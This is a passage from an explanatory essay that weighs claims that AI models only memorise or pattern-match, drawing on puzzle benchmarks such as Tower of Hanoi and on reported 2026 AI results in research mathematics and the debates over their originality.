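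A critic can support a claim of memorisation by showing that the model reproduces a text far more readily than similar texts it cannot have seen, as Cooper and colleagues did. This works even when the developer keeps the training data secret. If the answer is not a fixed text, the critic can alter the question and check whether the model still answers correctly. Finding the answer on the web is weaker evidence, because a model retains little of most text that it sees only once in training.

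People who say a model "cannot have memorised that" need evidence too. They may not know what was in the training data, and a solution that looks new may come from an obscure paper.

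## "Pattern matching, not reasoning": altered problems and harder puzzles

When a model solves a problem whose answer it cannot have memorised, critics may reply that it only recognised the type of problem and filled in the blanks, which they call pattern matching rather than reasoning. Researchers have tested this claim by altering school problems and making puzzles harder.

### Surface patterns and abstract patterns

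Some pattern matching is reasoning. "Every blick is a dorn, and Rill is a blick, so Rill is a dorn" is valid because every argument of the form "every A is a B, and x is an A, so x is a B" is valid. Someone who recognises that form and fills in the letters correctly has therefore reasoned, at least in a simple way. Pupils who carry the 1 when they add are also filling in a general pattern, in their case with numbers.

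ELIZA's templates had blanks too, so what matters is which features a match depends on. BERT used surface matching when it relied on the words that two sentences shared, which do not determine whether one follows from the other. A pupil who subtracts whenever a question contains the word "fewer" makes a similar mistake. Abstract matching depends only on the features that determine the answer, so it works with any names and any numbers.

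"Only pattern matching" therefore rules out reasoning only if it means matching surface patterns. That claim can be tested by changing a detail that doesn't affect the correct answer. A model that matches surface patterns may then change its answer, while one that matches abstract patterns should not.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a guest on Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), describes AI as an "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms. If she is right, a model might match abstract patterns reliably but not in the way people do, so showing that it does not reason like a human would not show that it does not reason at all.

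### From a failure to a missing ability

Tests like these are the basis for robustness arguments, which treat a model's failures as a reason to doubt an ability that its successes suggested. According to Grzankowski and colleagues, such an argument can only lower our confidence that the model has the ability, and only if nothing else explains the failure equally well. A system can have an ability (competence) but fail to display it on a particular occasion (performance), as when tired people garble sentences in a language whose grammar they know. A model may fail because a test also demands something unrelated to the ability, or because it runs out of room to compute.

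People also make systematic mistakes in kinds of reasoning they are capable of. In the conjunction fallacy, they judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Psychologists conclude that people use an unreliable shortcut in that setting, not that they cannot reason about probability. The same conclusion applies to a model only if its mistakes are also limited to particular settings. BERT failed on almost all the problems where its shortcut gave the wrong answer, so the shortcut explained its successes too.

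Grzankowski and colleagues also think critics should be able to say how different a new problem must be to count as a test of reasoning, though they admit the question is murky. If researchers change only the names in a familiar problem, a model may still answer from memory. Changing the whole scenario is a stricter test, but people's scores also depend on how familiar a problem's wording is.

Cappelen and Dever go further and describe a "performance-existence fallacy", the mistake of treating poor performance as evidence that a system lacks linguistic or cognitive capacities. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, yet nobody doubts that they have minds. Cappelen and Dever also imagine aliens with perfect memories who decide that humans are mindless because we can't recall everything that happened 742 days ago.

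The example works against anyone who infers from a few silly errors that a system has no mind at all. But most robustness arguments concern a single ability, and poor performance can make it much more likely that the ability is absent, even if it doesn't prove it. A child who gets every subtraction with borrowing wrong has probably not learnt to borrow, even though the child clearly has a mind.

### Multiplication in pieces

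In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested whether language models had learned general procedures. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It then solved nearly all problems of the sizes it had trained on and almost none of the larger ones, even when the training examples included the intermediate steps.

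To find out why, they drew each calculation as a graph whose nodes were single steps, such as multiplying two digits. Models did better when their training data contained larger parts of the same graph. The models also often got the first or last digits right when the rest of the answer was wrong. The last digit of 37 × 49, for instance, depends only on 7 × 9. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations they had seen and joining them together, without learning the whole procedure.

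There was good evidence that those models did this kind of matching, which goes deeper than wording but falls short of a general method. The paper also argues on theoretical grounds that small errors at each step compound until long calculations almost always fail. This is a weaker criticism of language models, because it applies to anybody who works through a long calculation without checking it.

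In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) revisited multiplication with reasoning models. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite numbers as polynomials, which labeled each digit with its place. With this prompt, it multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary one. Some errors therefore seem to come from losing track of which digit is which, but the new prompt also prescribed a method, which may explain part of the higher accuracy.

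### School problems with small changes

GSM8K is a widely used collection of school word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of its questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions, and their scores varied from one set of versions to another. But the strongest models lost very little; GPT-4o, for example, fell from about 95.2% to 94.9%.

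Adding an irrelevant clause reduced accuracy much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and, on Sunday, twice as many as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since small kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five. With such clauses added, accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points for the worst-affected model and by 17.5 for o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

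This is a plausible reading for the weaker models. However, the numbers in school problems nearly always matter, so a pupil might also assume that the five small kiwis were there for a reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test people on their problems, as McCoy and colleagues had done to show that their misleading sentences were not simply confusing. o1-preview also still solved about 77% of the problems with a distracting clause, which would be hard to explain if it were only reacting to surface features.

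Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new questions for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) instead of altering old ones. Their test, GSM1k, has about 1,200 problems that match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The strongest models lost little or nothing, so memorisation could not explain most of their performance.

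### Four puzzles from Apple

Some of the same Apple researchers then tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one.
- Checker Jumping: swap n red and n blue pieces in a row with one empty space. Pieces slide forward or jump over one piece of the other colour. The shortest solution has (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
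- River Crossing: take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move counted as failure.

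On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Every model's accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size, which varied by model and type of puzzle. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with eight discs and almost none with nine.

Models wrote out more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they unexpectedly began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them an algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

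In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating to LLMs", though he also saw a weakness in its argument. The headline of a Guardian column he wrote included the phrase "puzzles a child can do". Children can solve the Tower of Hanoi with a few discs, as could the models, but solving it with eight discs takes at least 255 moves.

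The algorithm experiment is the most informative part of the paper. If a model fails because it does not know the method, telling it the method should help. It did not help with the Tower of Hanoi, which suggests that the trouble lay in carrying out the method. The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence, because the researchers supplied a trial-and-error search that backs out of dead ends, and following it by hand could take far more steps than the solution itself.

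### Output limits and impossible crossings

The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days. Lawsen credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply's strongest point is that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. A boat that holds three cannot get six or more pairs across, but Shojaee and colleagues scored the models as failing these puzzles. Lawsen adds that models were penalised for recognising this, but quotes no model that did recognise it.

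Lawsen also argued that the required answers were too long. At about 10 tokens per move, a list of moves for 15 discs takes 330,000 tokens, five times Claude's limit. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the 15-disc solution, and they almost always wrote a correct one.

The reply also has serious faults. Its first version assumed that models list all their moves again at every step, and its formula used twice as many tokens per move as the text stated. In the corrected version, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for about 12 discs, yet most models' accuracy collapsed before nine. Lawsen now suggests that the models stopped early by choice, but that cannot explain an illegal move partway through, and in the original experiment the first mistake in an eight-disc solution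 typically came around move 40 or 50. Lawsen also concedes that the program test had too few trials for firm statistics. The program is a textbook exercise, so a model could write it from memory.

Shojaee and colleagues have since removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs and now restrict River Crossing to fewer than six pairs. The larger crossings have no solution, though they describe them only as "less suitable" for testing planning. They correctly point out that the collapse in River Crossing usually began at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings.

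They also defend their ban on programs by comparing it to an exam on integration, where the teacher already has the answers and wants to know whether the pupils understand. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure what a model can do unaided. But they also cite the Chinese Room, which does not help their case. Searle assumed that the room's answers were perfect, so on his view, failing at eight discs or solving eighty would make no difference to whether a model understands.

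Later experiments partly support each side. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight or more discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving discs back and forth legally without making progress. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found that none of the answers to its Hanoi puzzles was cut off by a 30,000-token limit, so output limits were not the main cause of the failures.

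On the river crossings, by contrast, Gemini reliably solved even puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four when it was given only solvable ones. This takes little reasoning, because the boat can take two pairs over and bring one pair back until everyone is across, and nobody is ever without an agent. Gemini had most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where few solutions exist, so the size of a puzzle is a poor measure of how much reasoning it requires.

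### Ten discs at 99.9 per cent

Accuracy can collapse even when a solver knows the method. To move n discs in the Tower of Hanoi, a solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to its destination, and then moves the n − 1 discs on top of it. Each added disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If a solver gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect solution is p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1.

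| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | effectively zero |

The solver in this table knows the method throughout and has the same chance of making a mistake on every move. To have an even chance of solving the puzzle with 15 discs, it must average no more than one mistake in about 47,000 moves. A steep fall in the score therefore does not show that a solver lacks the method.

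But the calculation does not fit Apple's data well. Claude solved the five-disc puzzle almost every time. If its mistakes with eight discs typically began around move 40, its accuracy with eight discs was about 97.5% per move. At that rate, it would have solved fewer than half of the five-disc puzzles. It also sometimes failed earlier with 12 discs than with 10. So the error rate per move must have changed with the size of the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues take such inconsistencies as evidence that models do not apply an algorithm in the same way at every scale.

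Raju and Netrapalli offer another explanation. They too found that a constant, independent error rate fits badly. They propose that a network pays slightly wrong amounts of attention to the tokens in its context, that these errors add up as the task gets longer, and that an answer goes wrong when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, a rate of noise, and q, roughly the number of ways to go wrong. When q is 2, the accuracy for a task of length c becomes

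a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

If a model scores 99% at some length, by this formula it scores about 68% at twice that length and 25% at four times. If its errors were independent, it would still score about 96% at four times the length. So accumulating noise can produce a long run of near-perfect scores followed by a sudden drop.

They tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks. For the Tower of Hanoi, they relabelled the discs at random so that models could not recite a solution, and supplied a simple rule for choosing each move. Accuracy still collapsed, following the curve the formula predicted. This shows that a collapse can look the same even when the model has been given the method, though the good fit does not prove that noise in attention is the cause.

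The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, and the model's errors were erratic. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made it follow one method, its scores fitted the curve. This supports one of the Apple researchers' points, that a model may know a procedure but not use it consistently.

### What newer models still get wrong

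*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) extended Apple's approach to nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and to newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers again report sharp drops, often of more than 50%, and find that writing more reasoning does not reliably help. Their interpretation is less convincing than their data, because they assume that a model which truly reasons would decline gradually and that an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. Yet the same paper calculates that small independent errors would cause a "sharp collapse" in the Tower of Hanoi.

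Newer models have done much better in Blocks World. The models Apple tested failed completely by around 30 blocks. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro succeeds at such tasks, and the length of its reasoning now grows in proportion to the complexity of the plan instead of shrinking. In its written reasoning, the model lists the blocks on top of each one it needs and clears them in order, which is a general method for the puzzle.

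Models can also produce long solutions when a program divides up the work. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, asked a small model for one Hanoi move at a time and took votes on each move. They solved the 20-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They supplied the strategy, so the test was whether the model could carry it out, not whether it could discover one. Nobody had told Gemini how to choose the next move from a half-finished position, which may also explain why it failed when it had to continue from one.

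Voting works when mistakes are rare and scattered. Suppose a model chooses the wrong move 8% of the time, always the same wrong one, and a program keeps asking until one move leads by five votes. The wrong move wins with probability 1/(1 + (0.92/0.08)⁵), or about once in 200,000 decisions. At that rate, a 12-disc solution succeeds about 98% of the time. But if the model chooses the wrong move more often than the right one, more votes make the mistake more likely.

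Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this problem in Checker Jumping. They gave models the best strategy, banned outside tools and asked for one move at a time. Most moves were easy, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few wrong more than half the time. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 pieces a side, none with 15, and 96% with 16. Neither the length of the task nor a missing strategy can explain that pattern.

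Pushkin and Abbé reduced these failures by having the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its separate answers disagreed, which could reveal that a choice was bad. GPT-5.2 then solved every puzzle with 13 to 16 pieces a side and 80% of those with 17, which take 323 moves. A year earlier, the models Apple tested had been failing at four pieces a side, which takes 24 moves. The comparison favors GPT-5.2 because it had a good strategy and a program to manage its attempts, though it was running at a low reasoning setting.

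The remaining failures are therefore more specific than a general inability to reason. Without tools or checks, these models can still lose their place in long, exact procedures, and they can repeat the same mistake at a particular step no matter how many times a program queries them. Different models mostly fail at different steps, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest combining several models to get past those steps.

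## Research mathematics: "only counterexamples", "only known techniques"

Apple's puzzles all had known solutions, so a model that solved them might only be applying a textbook method. Research problems can show whether a model finds new methods, but only if nobody has already solved them.

In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had found the solutions in existing papers. Binder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that the problems were so obscure that few people had realised the answers had already been published.

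The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists Erdős's problems as open or solved. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. An "open" label on the site was therefore weak evidence that a problem was unsolved.

Critics who said that GPT-5 had only looked up the answers were right, and anyone could confirm this by reading the papers. The searches were still useful, and Scientific American described the technology as a "mathematical search engine". But the same article's much broader claim that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math" was soon out of date.

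### The results of 2026

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had once tried to disprove it and failed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. On 19 July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial formulas can be reversed. He had found it with Claude Fable 5.

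On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that nobody had made progress on the main question in any of them for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that by 21 September a newer model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and more than 100 other open problems.

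The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October covered 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of these problems and proved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean certificates accompanied 42% of the results. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

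### "Only counterexamples"

A counterexample is an object that shows a general claim is false, as the number 2 does for the claim that all primes are odd. In August the Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist Timothy Gowers noticed that nearly all the most famous problems language models had solved were settled by counterexamples. *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) lists four: the unit-distance and Jacobian conjectures and two of OpenAI's ten August results. Gowers also wrote that models "can find proofs of difficult statements as well".

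Gowers warned that it is hard to say what counts as a counterexample. Ivan Vinogradov proved that beyond some number N, every odd number is the sum of three primes. His theorem refutes the claim that no such N exists, but nobody calls it a counterexample. Gowers thought that people use the word mainly when they had good reason to believe the claim that turned out to be false. One of his own four cases was OpenAI's construction of the first non-sofic group, meaning a group that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate in a certain sense. Few experts had been confident that no such group existed, so he preferred to call it an example rather than a counterexample.

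The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* summarised Gowers's post fairly and complained that another site had portrayed him as a sceptic. But its own headline left out the proofs he had mentioned, and the article said that a counterexample needs only "a single object, and permission to keep guessing until you have it". That description fits the Jacobian counterexample, which a reader can check with algebra, but not the non-sofic group, because someone who proposes such a group must still prove that every possible approximation of it fails.

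Gowers's fourth case also needed more than one object. Suppose someone joins every pair of points in a set with a line in one of k colours. If there are enough points, three of them must form a triangle of a single colour. OpenAI's model proved that the number of points needed grows faster than exponentially as k increases, which requires a construction for every k.

At least six of the ten August results were also general proofs or bounds. One limits how densely spheres can fill a high-dimensional space in any arrangement. So the claim "only counterexamples" was already false in August, though Gowers's more careful observation about the most famous results was correct.

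Two months later, his observation no longer described the most famous results either. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples (21%) among the 372 results of October. Binder ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in the titles and abstracts of papers. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, explicit counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the past decade. Disproofs of all kinds made up a third of both.

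The gap between a fifth and a quarter is too small to show that AI is worse than people at finding counterexamples. At the average rate since 1975, people resolve about 35 of the top 300 problems in a decade, so the gap amounts to about two problems. But if AI had a special talent for counterexamples, they should have made up a clearly larger share of its results than of people's, and they did not. The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about infinitely many cases, so a counterexample could only have disproved it.

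### "Only obscure problems"

It was fair to complain that the ten Erdős problems of 2025 were obscure. If that complaint applied to AI's results in general, models should solve a smaller share of famous problems than of little-known ones, but Binder's ranking doesn't show this pattern.

| Rank by number of mentions | Solved 1975–2025 | Solved May–November 2026 | Increase in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
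| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47 times |

Thirty-two of the top 100 problems were resolved in six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. Mentions measure attention rather than depth, but a problem that mathematicians mention often is not obscure. Binder suggests that luck or extra effort may explain the high figure for the top ten.

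Specialists had the same impression. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses to the October release, includes one from Xiaolei Wu, who opened the list of group theory results and found "almost all the major open problems in my field". Wu also noticed people "still claiming that the problems solved in their fields were actually not so important".

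Models still fail on most hard problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five AI models on 68 of the 652 Erdős problems that remained open, chosen for interest and difficulty. The models had $300 to spend on each problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four solved none. This is better evidence about a typical attempt than any list of successes, because Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the problems in advance and reported every failure. But it measures what those five models can do with $300 per problem, not whether the problems AI has solved are important.

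A related complaint is that the results have no practical use, but this would also be a reason to dismiss most pure mathematics done by people. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) agreed that he knew of no direct applications of the October results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers use constantly, but by far too little to notice. He added that people who keep raising this complaint do not understand how mathematical progress eventually benefits science and technology.

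### "Only brute force"

On 29 November the commentator Jim Stewartson described the AI proofs as the work of chatbots that "persistently try infinite combinations of existing math constructs" until something passes the check. In *Mathocalypse*, Stewartson (2026) called this brute force, as critics had called Deep Blue's search. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second, and some figures are now available for mathematics too.

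The average October result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. Binder's estimate for nine problems with usable data is similar, at a mean of $110 each. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

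Twenty million tokens would fill perhaps 150 long books, but it is tiny for a blind search. Deep Blue examined ten times as many chess positions in one second as there are tokens in the highest of these estimates. If each attempt at a proof took 10,000 tokens, the model could make 2,000 attempts. A proof that depends on 20 choices with ten options each has 10²⁰ possible routes, so a model that finds it within 2,000 attempts must be very good at choosing where to look.

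But the average covers only successes, and Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it failed on nine out of ten. If each failure used as much as a success, the total per solved problem was about 11 times the stated amount. Critics could not make this correction in August because OpenAI had admitted to failures on other major problems without saying how many. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* pointed out this omission and called the denominator "the missing number".

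Some famous results were far more expensive. Binder estimates that solving the Navier–Stokes problem cost $2.7 million and took about 24,000 times as much computing as the average for the nine problems. "Brute force" fits that search better, though even one this large has to be selective.

Gowers suggested a more careful version of the argument in August. He thought that models use wide knowledge to make many attempts, few of them very original, until one works, while a human mathematician relies more on a "nose", a sense of which approaches are leading somewhere. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often claimed to have reduced the problem to a narrower one, which he said sounds "very promising until it has happened five times".

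He doubted that models would easily acquire a nose for promising approaches, since published proofs leave out the dead ends that came before them. But he noted that people learn research largely by doing it, and reinforcement learning on checkable proofs lets models do the same. He also admitted that models might be as good at this as people within a year or two.

If his version is right, models should do worst on problems where every approach branches into too many others for even a fast machine to explore. Someone could check whether the roughly 3,600 problems that OpenAI's model failed to solve are of this kind. This would be hard, because nobody can measure how widely a problem branches before solving it.

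### "Only known techniques"

Gowers described a common reaction among experts. They were amazed that a model had solved a problem, but after reading the solution they decided that the method was not very new and that a specialist with the right small hint could have found it. That judgment is often correct. Whether it makes the achievement small depends on how much human mathematics would count as new by the same standard.

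Roman Sauer, in the Proofs and Prompts collection, repeated a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks that they apply again and again. One of his own replaces a smooth geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of changing systems. OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" used this trick and two papers based on it. Sauer recognised the trick as his own and called the solutions "deeply creative".

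David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, had a similar experience with his own work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, an essay written before the August results, he recalls a definition that felt like a stroke of genius and later helped him settle a well-known conjecture. He then discovered that it was essentially the same as an existing construction in a distant branch of mathematics.

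Bessis used the name "Overhang" for all the results that people could obtain by connecting ideas already in the literature. He expected it to be gigantic, because a professional mathematician has typically read only a few hundred of the millions of papers. Some connections of this kind are celebrated. In the 1970s John McKay noticed that 196,883, a number from the study of symmetry, is one less than 196,884, a number from the apparently unrelated theory of modular forms. Richard Borcherds later won a Fields Medal for proving that this was no coincidence. If "recombination" includes work like this, calling a result recombination is a poor reason to dismiss it.

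Some mathematicians apply the test to people as well. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes judging a human author's contribution by subtracting every part that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the author did it by hand. What remains might be the choice of problem or a decisive observation. The rule is consistent, but the same paper would lose merit each time the tools improved.

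A critic could make the stronger claim that models can reuse techniques but cannot invent them. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI published in October, bears on this claim. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even slightly better answers than a standard approximate method gives is as hard as solving the problems exactly. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, sent her first impressions to Aaronson, her husband. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", and she called it "alien craziness". A code here is a way of writing information so that a few random checks reveal errors, and this one was neither of the two that specialists usually try.

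Moshkovitz formed her judgment after one evening with a badly written paper, and Aaronson noted that people had understood almost none of the October proofs so far. Her judgment therefore deserves caution, as do early verdicts that a proof contains nothing new. But she knew which ideas others had tried, so her surprise is good evidence against the claim that models only apply standard methods.

Verdicts also differ because some critics judge the originality of a proof's methods and others judge its result. Another October paper proves part of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain solutions of an equation, the zeros of the zeta function, all have real part 1/2. The paper shows that none has a real part above 7/8. It follows that the number of primes up to x differs from the predicted number by at most about x^(7/8), compared with about √x if the full hypothesis holds. For x = 10¹⁶,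 ignoring smaller factors, these bounds are 10¹⁴ and 10⁸. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, and Leech and colleagues quote an early verdict of "nothing much" on its originality. They also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called it a result "no one ever imagined would be proved" without the full hypothesis.

Gowers said he would be convinced that models had overcome the limits he suspected if they produced a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution to the cap-set problem, with a method that came to seem natural in hindsight. The problem is to find how large a set of points in a certain finite space can be if no three lie on a line, and mathematicians solved it with a method unlike anything he had considered. The Unique Games proof was that surprising, at least to Moshkovitz. She still suspects that a proof using a more natural code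 exists, so the method may not come to seem natural.

Even a very original idea might have come from an obscure paper in the training data. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from copying a published solution to combining known results in ways that "can amount to legitimate research-level mathematics". They say it can be hard to tell where a given solution falls. The Erdős episode lies at the copying end. Critics who place later results there should name the paper that contains the solution, as they could in 2025.

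### Proving theorems and understanding them

Many mathematicians accept that all these results are correct, important and even original, but still deny that AI has mastered mathematics. They say that proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and that the purpose of the subject is human understanding. This is a much stronger position, because even many more proofs by AI would not refute it.

Bessis's example from his own career is what he considers his second-best theorem. The hard part was finding the right definitions, and the proof was easy once he had them. Other mathematicians nevertheless rewarded him mainly for the conjecture he used those definitions to settle. He thinks this system worked for centuries because hardly anyone could settle a major conjecture without also creating new concepts, so a theorem was reliable evidence of a deeper achievement. It no longer is, because models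 can now produce the theorem without the concepts.

He could point to First Proof, an early test for which eleven mathematicians released ten questions from their own unpublished research in February 2026. AI teams together solved between six and eight, by the mathematician Daniel Litt's count, but Litt found many correct solutions very badly written. He added that the models "usually just plow ahead", while human authors often develop useful new objects and terminology.

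In another case Bessis describes, the company Math Inc used AI to translate Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning work on packing spheres into Lean. A computer could check the resulting 200,000 lines, but maintainers of Lean's mathematics library objected that they lacked general definitions that others could build on. Bessis expects a growing number of theorems that are certainly true but that nobody understands.

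Najib Idrissi, who uses language models a great deal in his research, agrees with most of this. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (Idrissi, 2026), he writes that a hundred times more theorems would not make his mathematical life a hundred times better, and that he has seen little evidence of models building theories. But he refuses to treat theorem-proving merely as a sign of something else, because knowing that a statement is true can be enormously valuable even when the proof explains nothing. If an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years, he would be very interested, but he would consider the work unfinished until he understood why the answer was true.

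Idrissi's version is the most defensible because it gives the proofs full credit and identifies what is still missing. It also contradicts the view that an unreadable proof is worthless.

### Did mathematicians say this before 2026?

If a mathematician began to stress the importance of understanding only after machines started proving theorems, that would be a warning sign, because the mathematician would be retreating to a new claim. Bessis admits that appealing to understanding "sounds like an all-too-convenient excuse".

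The written record supports him. William Thurston, the 1982 Fields medalist, argued in a 1994 essay that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding, not just how they prove theorems. In 2010 he wrote, "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis made similar points in a book he wrote about five years before his essay, and quoted René Descartes's 1628 complaint that the ancient Greeks had published barren truths instead of teaching their method. DeMillo and Lipton made a related argument in 1979. Idrissi cites Thurston to show that mathematicians are not inventing a "consolation prize".

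But the profession as a whole did not act on this view. G. H. Hardy, a leading English mathematician of the last century, wrote that "exposition, criticism, appreciation, is work for second-rate minds". Bessis himself says that the best jobs went to people who proved the hardest theorems, while definitions counted for nothing. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, adds that mathematicians used to boast that their subject was completely objective, citing formal proof, in which every step follows mechanically from axioms. He calls this a "convenient lie", since they never wrote their papers that way, but AI companies took the public standard literally and met it.

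Individuals who held the view early are therefore not moving the goalposts, as some do after each new success in chess or the Olympiad. Institutions that hired and promoted people for solving open problems have more to explain if they now change their criteria. They may well be right to change them, since solving open problems may turn out to measure less than people had thought, as chess did. But Sauer warned that if mathematicians "defensively narrow" their subject to whatever still seems human, they will end up with a shrinking role.

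Part of the claim about understanding states what people value, so no evidence about AI could overturn it. Another part predicts that models will remain poor at forming concepts and at producing proofs that people can learn from. However, Bessis thinks machines will probably surpass people at every kind of mathematical creativity eventually, though he did not see this as a simple continuation of current trends. His judgement of those trends was imperfect. To show how the public might misread a success, he imagined a company proving the Riemann hypothesis a year later in two million lines of Lean. He said he did not expect exactly that to happen, but the real proof arrived in less than a year.

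AI proofs already show signs of adding to human understanding. When OpenAI published its August results, it listed five papers that mathematicians had written since May to extend or apply the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture. In one, Bloom and three co-authors showed that another well-known conjecture, about sums and products, is false for the real numbers. Models can also help people read AI proofs. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI, so she asked GPT-6 Astra to state what a central part of the construction achieves. It gave her reasonable statements by combining claims scattered throughout the paper.

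## Why people minimise AI progress: the psychological evidence

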